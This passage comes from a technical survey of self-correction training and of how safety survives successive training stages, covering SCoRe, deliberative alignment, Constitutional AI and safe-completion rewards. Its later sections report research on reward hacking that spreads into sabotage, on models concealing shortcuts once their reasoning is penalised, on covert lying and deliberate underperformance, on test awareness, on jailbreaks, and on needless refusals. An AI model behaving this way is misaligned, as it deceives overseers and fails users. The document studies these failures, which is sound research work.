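In SCoRe's first stage, RL rewards only the second answer, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. This makes it harder for the model to increase its reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to improve on a bad one.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second one's reward:

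$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1),\qquad \alpha=10$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| First answer | Second answer | Second answer's reward without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 |

SCoRe credits each answer only with its own reward, so the first answer still gets a higher reward for being right. This prevents the model from making deliberate mistakes at first to collect the 11 points.

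Training on MATH took 3,000 steps with a batch size of 512. Afterwards the model solved 60.0 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and 64.4 per cent at the second. The paper's main result, a gain of 15.6 points, is the change in the difference between second- and first-attempt accuracy, from −11.2 before training to +4.4 after. Most of the gain came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where it did so fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 per cent. A model that repeated its first answer every time would have gained 11.2 of the 15.6 points.

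The programming results are better evidence that RL taught the model to correct its mistakes. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short Python exercises and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, the share of problems fixed at the second attempt rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per cent, and the share spoiled fell from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. The trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4 per cent on the first attempt to 64.6 per cent on the second, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this is a gain of 20 programs.

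Being able to repair another model's programs evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can correct its own. A model trained with Pair-SFT did nearly as well as one trained with SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written by another model (59.8 against 60.6 per cent), but on its own programs, its second attempt was 1.8 points worse than its first.

Kumar and colleagues then removed parts of the method, again on MATH:

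| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| RL on single answers only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of online RL in the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |

Ordinary RL gave the best first answers, but its second attempts were less accurate than its first, which is strong evidence that self-correction needs its own training. The evidence for each part of that training is weaker. Removing the first stage or the bonus reduced the gain from first to second attempt by 9 to 11 problems out of 500. Replacing online RL with STaR had a larger effect, lowering final accuracy by 6 points.

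The practical benefit on MATH is modest. SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points more accurate than the single answers of the model trained by ordinary RL, but each required writing two solutions. Self-correction was more useful when combined with voting. Taking the most common answer from 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, correcting each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

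### S²R: a little SFT, then RL

*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to running SFT before RL. Its models solve a problem, judge the solution and try again if they judge it wrong, all within one answer. The SFT examples contain one to four attempts, with more for harder problems, and the failed attempts come from the model itself. The loss excludes these failed attempts, so the model learns to recognise mistakes without being trained to imitate them.

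When asked to check a solution, models tended to solve the problem again and compare the results. Ma and colleagues found that models checking this way were more accurate overall but tended to approve wrong answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving caught 57 per cent of wrong first answers, while checking without re-solving caught 68 per cent. They used checks without re-solving in the SFT data.

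RL then rewarded the correctness of the final solution. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | SFT examples | RL problems | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3,111 | 10,000 | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 4,366 | 9,601 | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,614 | 9,601 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 |

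SFT produced nearly 90 per cent of the gain for the first model and almost none for Llama. But these scores measure final answers, and much of the first model's gain has little to do with self-correction. It started as a base model, and the vendor's instruction-tuned version scores 59.9. SFT on the same number of solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, brought the base model to 58.4.

In more direct measurements on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL raised the share of wrong first answers that the model fixed and lowered the share of right first answers that it changed to wrong ones. SFT had taught the model to check its answers, and RL made those checks more reliable.

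Fresh samples mattered less here than in SCoRe. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 61.2 and 61.6 after RL on stored rollouts, depending on the reward, and between 62.0 and 62.4 after online RL. The earlier SFT on the model's own failures may explain part of the difference from SCoRe, since it had already taught the model to make a second attempt.

### ReVISE: preference training without RL

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) teaches self-correction without RL. After each answer, the model emits a marker meaning either "stop" or "revise". Training has two stages and combines the DPO and SFT losses on pairs built from the model's own answers. In the first stage, the preferred choice is to stop after a right answer and revise after a wrong one. In the second, the preferred continuation of a wrong answer also includes a correct solution.

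On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 22.1 per cent after ordinary SFT and 28.1 after ReVISE. The same model scored 26.2 after further SFT on its own correct answers. Lee and colleagues used 50,000 training examples for MATH, where an 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.8 after SFT and 33.6 after ReVISE.

The preference loss was essential, because training with the SFT loss alone lowered the GSM8K score by 10.3 points. The order of the stages was also essential, since teaching both skills at once gave only 22.6. Revising the first answer did better than keeping it or sampling a new one, so the model was making some use of its failed attempt.

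These results show that offline methods can teach some self-correction, though the conditions were easy. By the formula above, a model that is right 28 per cent of the time gains even if it spoils right answers at twice the rate it fixes wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right more than half the time, so it could gain only by fixing wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones.

### Agent-Reflex: recovering from failed actions

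Agents usually get feedback through error messages and complaints. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to respond to this feedback, so they mostly measured revision with outside help. They built 557 simulated services, made the services' tools fail in realistic ways, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. They extracted 1,170 recovery rules from these comparisons.

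SFT used 54,000 episodes, all written by Qwen3-8B. In one type, the simulator returned to just before the model's first mistake, and the model continued with a relevant rule as a hint. If the episode succeeded, Dong and colleagues kept it and deleted the hint, so the model learned to recover without one. In another type, a simulated user pointed out the mistake. Some of these users gave wrong advice, to stop the model from simply obeying. RL followed on about 2,500 tasks, with eight rollouts per task, including two in which tools failed. RL also included on-policy distillation from a copy of the model that was given the rules.

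On a benchmark of tasks with unreliable tools and confusing users, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 12.3 to 29.1. Dong and colleagues don't report GPU-hours. They also give no score after SFT alone, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from SFT and how much from RL. On the benchmark's two parts, removing the episodes that resumed at the model's own mistake lowered the scores by 4.6 and 3.4 points, while removing the distillation lowered them by 2.2 and 2.8. The SFT data on recovering from mistakes therefore contributed at least as much as the distillation.

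### The self-correction blind spot

One reason models miss their own mistakes is that they treat an error differently depending on who seems to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in two places, the user's message and the beginning of the model's own answer. If a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a model will usually object. If the model's own answer opens with the same statement, it may simply end there. Tsui measures the difference as

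$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 20 of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. These models could evidently have corrected many of the errors they left in their own answers. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training.

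Tsui traces the problem to SFT data. In popular instruction datasets, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people write and prefer polished answers. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Two passes of SFT on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's blind spot by 76.0 per cent. The habit carried over to mathematics, which made up most of the tests but under 2 per cent of the examples.

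This can be reconciled with Kumar and colleagues' finding that SFT was inadequate. Their SFT model also improved at correcting fixed first answers, which resemble planted errors, but not at correcting its own mistakes. When Tsui collected errors that models had made naturally and presented them to the same models as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise most of the others. The blind spot is real, but it accounts for a smaller share of everyday mistakes than the 64.5 per cent figure suggests.

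### What RL-trained reasoning models do

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own answers than errors from elsewhere. RL can produce self-correction without demonstrations, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and SFT can then teach it to other models. Two Llama models that DeepSeek trained only by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had blind spots 84.1 per cent smaller on average than the models Tsui compared them with.

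Self-correction also depends on the model's mode. Qwen3-14B can answer directly or reason first, using the same weights. It recovered from 84 per cent of planted errors when it reasoned and from 12 per cent when it answered directly. Adding "Wait" in the direct mode raised that to 87 per cent. RL had not removed the blind spot from the direct mode, which a developer might choose for quick answers to ordinary questions.

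Self-correction is also harder to measure in reasoning models because they do much of it before answering. Comparing their first and second answers may show little change even if they correct themselves constantly.

### From mathematics to harmful and false answers

Self-correction learned on mathematics seems to help with other kinds of reasoning. After Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics, its score on StrategyQA, a set of general questions that take several steps to answer, rose from 61.1 to 90.8 per cent. Most of that gain came with SFT, which also taught the base model how to answer questions, so self-correction may account for only part of it.

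There is little direct evidence on whether models can learn to correct alignment failures. Tsui's planted errors were all harmless slips in arithmetic or logic. The naturally occurring errors included false factual statements, and the models caught few of them. Lee and colleagues describe earlier safety research that taught models to emit a reset marker, abandon an unsafe answer and refuse instead. Because that research trained self-correction directly on safety, it doesn't show that practice on mathematics would have the same effect. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, and the rewritten answers are used as training data.

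DeepSeek-R1 gives some reason to doubt that learning to correct reasoning errors also teaches a model to catch harmful output. Its reasoning is full of self-correction, yet it was easy to jailbreak. A wrong calculation often leads to a contradiction that the model can detect. Instructions for making a weapon may contain no contradiction, so the model will reject them only if it also checks them for harm. A model that hasn't learned the maximum dose of ibuprofen can't correct a wrong figure by reasoning longer, because there is nothing to recalculate.

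SCoRe's reward would also be riskier outside mathematics. Its bonus multiplies the difference between two scores by ten, so it would magnify any mistakes a learned reward model made in scoring.

Frequent checking can do harm even when the checks are fairly good. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers about medicines and 980 are good. A self-check that repairs half of the 20 bad answers and spoils 2 per cent of the good ones will repair 10 answers and spoil about 20. A developer might still accept that if the repaired answers had contained dangerous doses and the spoiled ones had only become needless refusals.

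## Whether alignment gained in one stage survives the others

A training pipeline can improve a model's mathematics, coding and self-correction while making it less safe or less honest. DeepSeek-R1, for example, reasoned far better than DeepSeek-V3 but gave unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts more than twice as often. Developers therefore need to measure safety separately after each stage, using both the share of harmful requests that the model declines and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The second measure is needed because a refusal can count as safe and still fail the user. A parent who asks how much ibuprofen would poison a toddler, for instance, usually wants to know whether to call a doctor.

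### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early pipeline for training models to be harmless. Anthropic wanted to replace tens of thousands of human labels about harm with about ten written principles. It also wanted to fix a fault in its previous assistant, which often refused controversial questions and could then stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The assistant had learned this from crowdworkers, who rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

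The pipeline has four steps:

1. A model with training only in helpfulness answers a prompt designed to provoke harm. It criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it, then repeats this with other principles.
2. SFT teaches a pretrained model to reproduce the final rewritten answers.
3. The SFT model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chooses the better one according to a principle.
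4. These choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model for online RL.

In one example, the first answer recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the rewritten answer explained that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. SFT on such rewrites gives RL a better starting point, so RL needs less exploration and a shorter run. RL then makes the behaviour more reliable.

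Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so needless refusals counted against a model. Models overtrained with RL still became harsh towards users or added the same reassuring phrases to most answers.

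### Deliberative alignment and its ablation

In Constitutional AI, the principles determine which answers the model learns from, but training doesn't teach the model the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its safety policy directly to its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had seen no safety data, put the relevant part of the policy into the prompt, and had the model reason about it before answering. After a judge model removed poor examples, SFT trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy text deleted from the prompt, so the model had to learn the policy well enough to recall it unaided. Online RL followed, using a reward model that had access to the policy.

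In an example from OpenAI, a user asks in a letter-substitution cipher how to take payments the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the cipher as an attempt to get around its rules, and refuses. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without refusing more harmless requests. But o1 also reasoned better than GPT-4o, so the comparison can't separate the effect of safety training from that of general ability.

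OpenAI provided better evidence with an ablation on o1-mini, a smaller model, in which it left the safety data out of one stage or both. Including safety data in both SFT and RL gave the best results on disallowed content and jailbreaks, while including it in either stage alone gave intermediate results. However, the version with safety data in both stages refused more harmless requests than the version with none. The paper's introduction, reprinted with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, explains the roles of the two stages much as Bai and colleagues did. It says that SFT gives the model a strong tendency towards safe reasoning and RL refines it.

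Training a model on a safety policy doesn't necessarily replace what it learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies deliberative alignment to weaker models, using reasoning from stronger teacher models, and finds that the weaker models can keep unsafe behaviour from their base model. The choice of teacher also matters, because larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts.

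### Beam's safety training, stage by stage

Reflection tested Beam on both harmful and harmless requests at several stages of training. It trained Beam's alignment expert in safety with a version of deliberative alignment. A model with the safety policy in its prompt wrote several candidate answers with reasoning, and a judge discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it weighed principles instead of reciting the policy. After each round of training, Reflection looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers or needless refusals and added them to the data. Safety examples made up 1.6 per cent of the expert's final SFT set.

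In RL, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5 per cent. They included single questions, long conversations, jailbreaks and agent tasks. Reflection dropped any tasks that the SFT checkpoint already handled reliably. A judge model passed a response if it refused or redirected a harmful request, or answered a harmless one. For jailbreaks, the judge was also given the underlying request in plain form.

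The released model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answers 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, averaged over conversation turns and types of harm. Reflection also gives the relative change at each step, from which one can work out approximate earlier rates:

| Checkpoint | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment expert after SFT | about 86% | about 83% |
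| Alignment expert after RL | about 93% | about 74% |
| Beam after the experts' merger | 88.9% | 81.5% |

RL cut the share of harmful requests the expert answered from about 14% to 7%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests it refused from about 17% to 26%. On-policy distillation, which merged this expert with the agentic one, then reversed most of both changes. Reflection saw the same pattern throughout Beam's development.

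The mix of tasks may explain part of the shift during RL. Harmful tasks outnumbered harmless ones by five to one, so a model that refused everything would have passed 83 per cent of the safety tasks. In ordinary use, harmless requests probably outnumber harmful ones. If 50 of every 1,000 sensitive-looking requests are harmful, the expert after RL would answer about 2 fewer of the harmful ones than the released Beam, but it would refuse about 70 more of the harmless ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the 2 harmful answers contain.

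A larger model made the trade-off less severe. In early trials, Reflection increased the expert's size from about 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe the same. Needless refusals fell by 48.7 per cent, while correct handling of harmful requests fell by only 3.1 per cent.

### Why RL tends to forget less than SFT

A later stage can damage earlier training even if its data are unrelated to safety, because every stage changes the same weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much models forgot after learning a new task by SFT or by online RL. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task.

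An example shows why RL tends to stay closer. Suppose a model answers a kind of question correctly 31 per cent of the time, nearly always in its own style. The SFT demonstrations use another style, which the model almost never produces.

| | Correct, own style | Correct, demonstrator's style | Wrong | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0 |
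| After RL | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 | 1.2 |
| After SFT | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.6 |

Both trained models are always right. Idealised RL removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Its divergence is $-\log 0.31$, or 1.2, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. SFT also has to change the style, so its divergence is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6, which is almost four times as large.

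RL causes less forgetting because it keeps the model close to its starting point. In a small image-classification experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose its training labels to keep the model as close as possible to that point. This suggests that rejection sampling, which trains a model on its own best answers, should also cause less forgetting than training on another model's answers.

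The result is only partly reassuring for alignment. The tests of forgetting mostly measured capability, and a long RL run with no KL penalty can move a model far from its starting point. Even a model that stays close to its starting point on mathematics problems may no longer refuse requests it used to refuse.

### Safety lost in later training

Further SFT can cheaply remove refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents, and the model then followed almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also weakened its safety, though less severely. This second result matters more for a normal pipeline, whose later stages may contain no harmful data.

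Reasoning training can also undo safety. The model's reasoning may produce an innocent explanation for a harmful request, which leads it to comply without any jailbreak. For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' card numbers from a shop, a model might reason that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, even though the user has said nothing to suggest this.

Later training can also erode honesty. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes an attempt to stop o3 and o4-mini from covert actions such as lying, falsifying work, underperforming on purpose and hiding rule violations. SFT and RL on artificial agent tasks taught the models a written policy against such behaviour. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, though part of that drop probably came from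 o3 recognising that it was being tested. Hidden goals could persist, and later capability training eroded some of the gain.

Later RL doesn't always reduce safety. Olmo 3's safety score rose by nearly 15 points when Ai2 extended its RL run. The outcome depends on what the later stage rewards and how much it changes the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat preserving good behaviour between stages as a separate task that a pipeline has to include.

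### How answers become less varied

Alignment training also narrows the range of answers a model gives. Even a slight preference in the reward model can have this effect. Suppose five answers to a question about grief are equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 points higher than the others because its tone is more familiar. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula for the best model under a KL penalty makes that answer $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, times as likely as each of the others. After training, the model gives it 83 per cent of the time and each of the others 4 per cent.

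One measure of such narrowing is the branching factor, the effective number of choices a model has. It equals $e^H$, where $H$ is the average entropy. Five equally likely answers give a branching factor of 5, and the distribution after training gives about 2.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) applies this measure to each next token and compares base models with their aligned versions. Alignment concentrates probability sharply near the beginning of an answer. The branching factor then falls further as the answer gets longer, as it also does in base models. In one test, Yang took answers that a reasoning model had begun and made it continue differently from the 25th or the 200th token. Performance dropped substantially in both cases, so the model's line of reasoning was evidently set quite early.

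These comparisons measure the total loss from alignment without dividing it among SFT, preference training and RL. Song attributes much of this loss to preference objectives that reward too narrow a set of answers. Yue and colleagues provide separate evidence about RL. In their mathematics experiments, long runs on a small set of problems reduced the number of problems a model could solve when given many attempts.

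Low variety has some benefits for safety, since a model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request is better than one that refuses most of the time. But it can make an earlier mistake hard to correct. If preference training leaves a model refusing a harmless medical question 99 per cent of the time, a group of eight rollouts will contain an answer only 8 per cent of the time, so RL will rarely have an answer to reward.

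Some remedies act on the training data. Song describes DivPO, which selects good but rare answers as the preferred ones in each pair, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. Yang combines two models during generation, taking some tokens from the base model for variety and others from the aligned model for quality. This avoids retraining, but a developer must also run the base model, which has had no safety training.

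### New faults that online RL can create

Online RL can also teach a model bad behaviour that no earlier stage contained. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real RL environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways the reward had never encouraged, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

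Later safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in tests that resembled a chat, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. A developer who tested only chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

Penalising a fault can also hide it instead of removing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

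Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same concern applies to safety training, where the reasoning may reveal an intention that the answer conceals. OpenAI's later version of deliberative alignment scores only the final answer during RL (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). SFT still shapes the reasoning directly, because the model learns to reproduce examples of it, but it doesn't reward the model for finding new wording that a judge will accept.

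### Mixing safety data into every stage

The simplest precaution against forgetting is to continue safety training in later stages. The o1-mini ablation supports using safety data in both SFT and RL. Beam's results suggest that a small share can be enough to change behaviour, since safety tasks had a weight of only 5 per cent in an RL stage that halved harmful answers. Reflection published no results for other weights, so it is unknown whether 2 or 10 per cent would have given a better balance.

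In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a more general form of the idea with 15 objectives, including ethical compliance, accuracy and helpfulness. Their method starts PPO with one objective and adds the others one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. It adds the next objective when the current scores are close to their best in that stage, or when a time limit runs out.

The method also gives more weight to whichever objectives an answer serves badly. If $r_i$ is the score on objective $i$, between 0 and 1, its weight is

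$$w_i=\frac{e^{1-r_i}}{\sum_j e^{1-r_j}}$$

where $j$ runs over the objectives in use. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for ethical compliance gets weights of 0.38 and 0.62, for a total reward of 0.59. A plain average would be 0.65, so the weak score matters more.

The method scored an average of 5.5 points higher than the best of six alternatives with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 5.3 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one, across 16 held-out benchmarks covering toxicity, misinformation, helpfulness and other qualities. The alternatives included training on all objectives at once and training on them one at a time. Several were adapted to fit the same budget, and language models did the scoring, so the margin may not carry over to a large pipeline. The result still fits the evidence on forgetting, since a model is less likely to lose a behaviour that remains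 part of its reward.

Safety data also need to cover the situations in which the model will work, so a pipeline that includes agent training needs agentic safety tasks as well as conversations. In the Anthropic study, safety training on chat prompts alone did not remove the agentic misbehaviour, and making the training more varied was one of the remedies that worked.

### Placing safety training last

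If later capability training erodes safety, a developer can run the safety stage last so that no further training undoes it. Rufus-Air put RLHF last for a related reason, because its learned reward was the easiest to exploit. A late stage is also easy to repeat when the policy changes.

*Beyond SFT* (2025) examines safety training given to models that have already learned to reason. SFT on safety examples improved safety inconsistently, generalised poorly and, with some datasets, lowered scores in mathematics and science. RL improved safety more consistently across types of risk, including in IBM's Granite models. This agrees with the evidence that RL changes a model less than SFT does, but the study tested particular SFT datasets, and better ones might do less damage.

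A final stage can repair only the faults that its prompts bring out. The Anthropic model had already learned to cheat, and a last round of chat training barely changed its agentic behaviour. Preventing the cheating worked better. Inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in that setting, also worked. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage and other misbehaviour.

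The last stage also determines the final balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If Reflection had released the alignment expert straight after its safety RL, the model would have refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the test. A developer who puts safety training last has no later stage in which to correct such refusals, so the safety data must include enough harmless requests.

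### Rewarding safe help instead of refusal

Some needless refusals come from the reward. In refusal training, the model learns to judge whether a request is harmful, then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this can make a model too strict or too permissive. OpenAI's o3 refused a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance when the wording sounded suspicious, but gave full technical details when the same question was phrased like an engineering problem.

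Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model scores safety, $s$, and another scores helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h\cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes offering a good alternative when the model can't do what the user asks. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The invented scores below show how the formula ranks four possible answers.

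| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Products to keep apart, and what to do after an accident | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| The same, with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Full instructions for producing the gas | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the two scores were added instead of multiplied, the full instructions would get 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, so the reward would barely distinguish them. With multiplication, a clearly unsafe answer gets zero, however helpful it is, and a flat refusal gets very little.

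Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on models similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and amount of safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four answers to each. The model given safe-completion training was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its failures were less severe. Among safe answers, its helpfulness was slightly higher for harmless and ambiguous requests, and more than a point higher on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

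That last gain is partly due to the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and an answer with useful alternatives can score 3. The SFT stage also changed, and now taught the model to choose among a full answer, a limited one and a refusal with alternatives. The comparison therefore supports the method as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much the new reward contributed. It is still the best evidence here that developers can reduce refusals without accepting more harmful answers.

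The product depends heavily on the safety score. If the safety model fails to detect a danger and gives the full instructions a 1, they receive the highest reward in the table. Refusal training would not have rewarded extra detail in that way. A developer who uses this reward needs a safety model that can detect harmful detail in an otherwise reasonable answer.

### Teaching the reasons for rules before RL

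Deliberative alignment and Beam's version of it begin by teaching a model to reason about rules, so that RL can reinforce sound reasoning. The hope is that a model that understands why a rule exists will apply it to requests that the training examples didn't cover. It should also be less likely to refuse the parent who asks about ibuprofen, because the reason for withholding dangerous doses doesn't apply to that question.

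How the rules are written seems to matter. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) finds that long lists of detailed rules can make a model rigid, while simple rules with worked cases lead to more robust behaviour. It then applies RL to the model's own safety reasoning about such cases. The resulting models were less harmful, resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests, while keeping their general usefulness.

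Training on reasoning examples may also change how a model refuses, as well as how often. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary SFT, SFT on reasoning, and ORPO, which combines imitation and preference learning in a single loss. They found that how the models computed a refusal internally depended on the training method as well as the safety data. Two models with the same refusal rate could therefore respond differently when later training or tampering disturbs those computations.

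In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that none of this addresses the most serious risk. Reasoning about a policy helps a model avoid mistakes if its goal is already to follow that policy. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning to find behaviour that the rules don't forbid. He also points out that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests predated the method, so attackers had not yet adapted to it.

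The anti-scheming experiments partly answer this objection, because covert actions became much rarer after training on a policy that included honesty. They also partly support it, because hidden goals could survive and the model's awareness of being tested made the improvement hard to interpret. The evidence for teaching reasons before RL is good for ordinary misuse, where o1 and Beam both improved, but much weaker for deliberate deception.

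A model that writes out safety reasoning even for plainly harmless requests also uses more computation in everyday service. The extra tokens may hardly matter for a large reasoning model, but they slow every answer on a phone. Some developers therefore train small models to reason about safety only when a request looks like a jailbreak.
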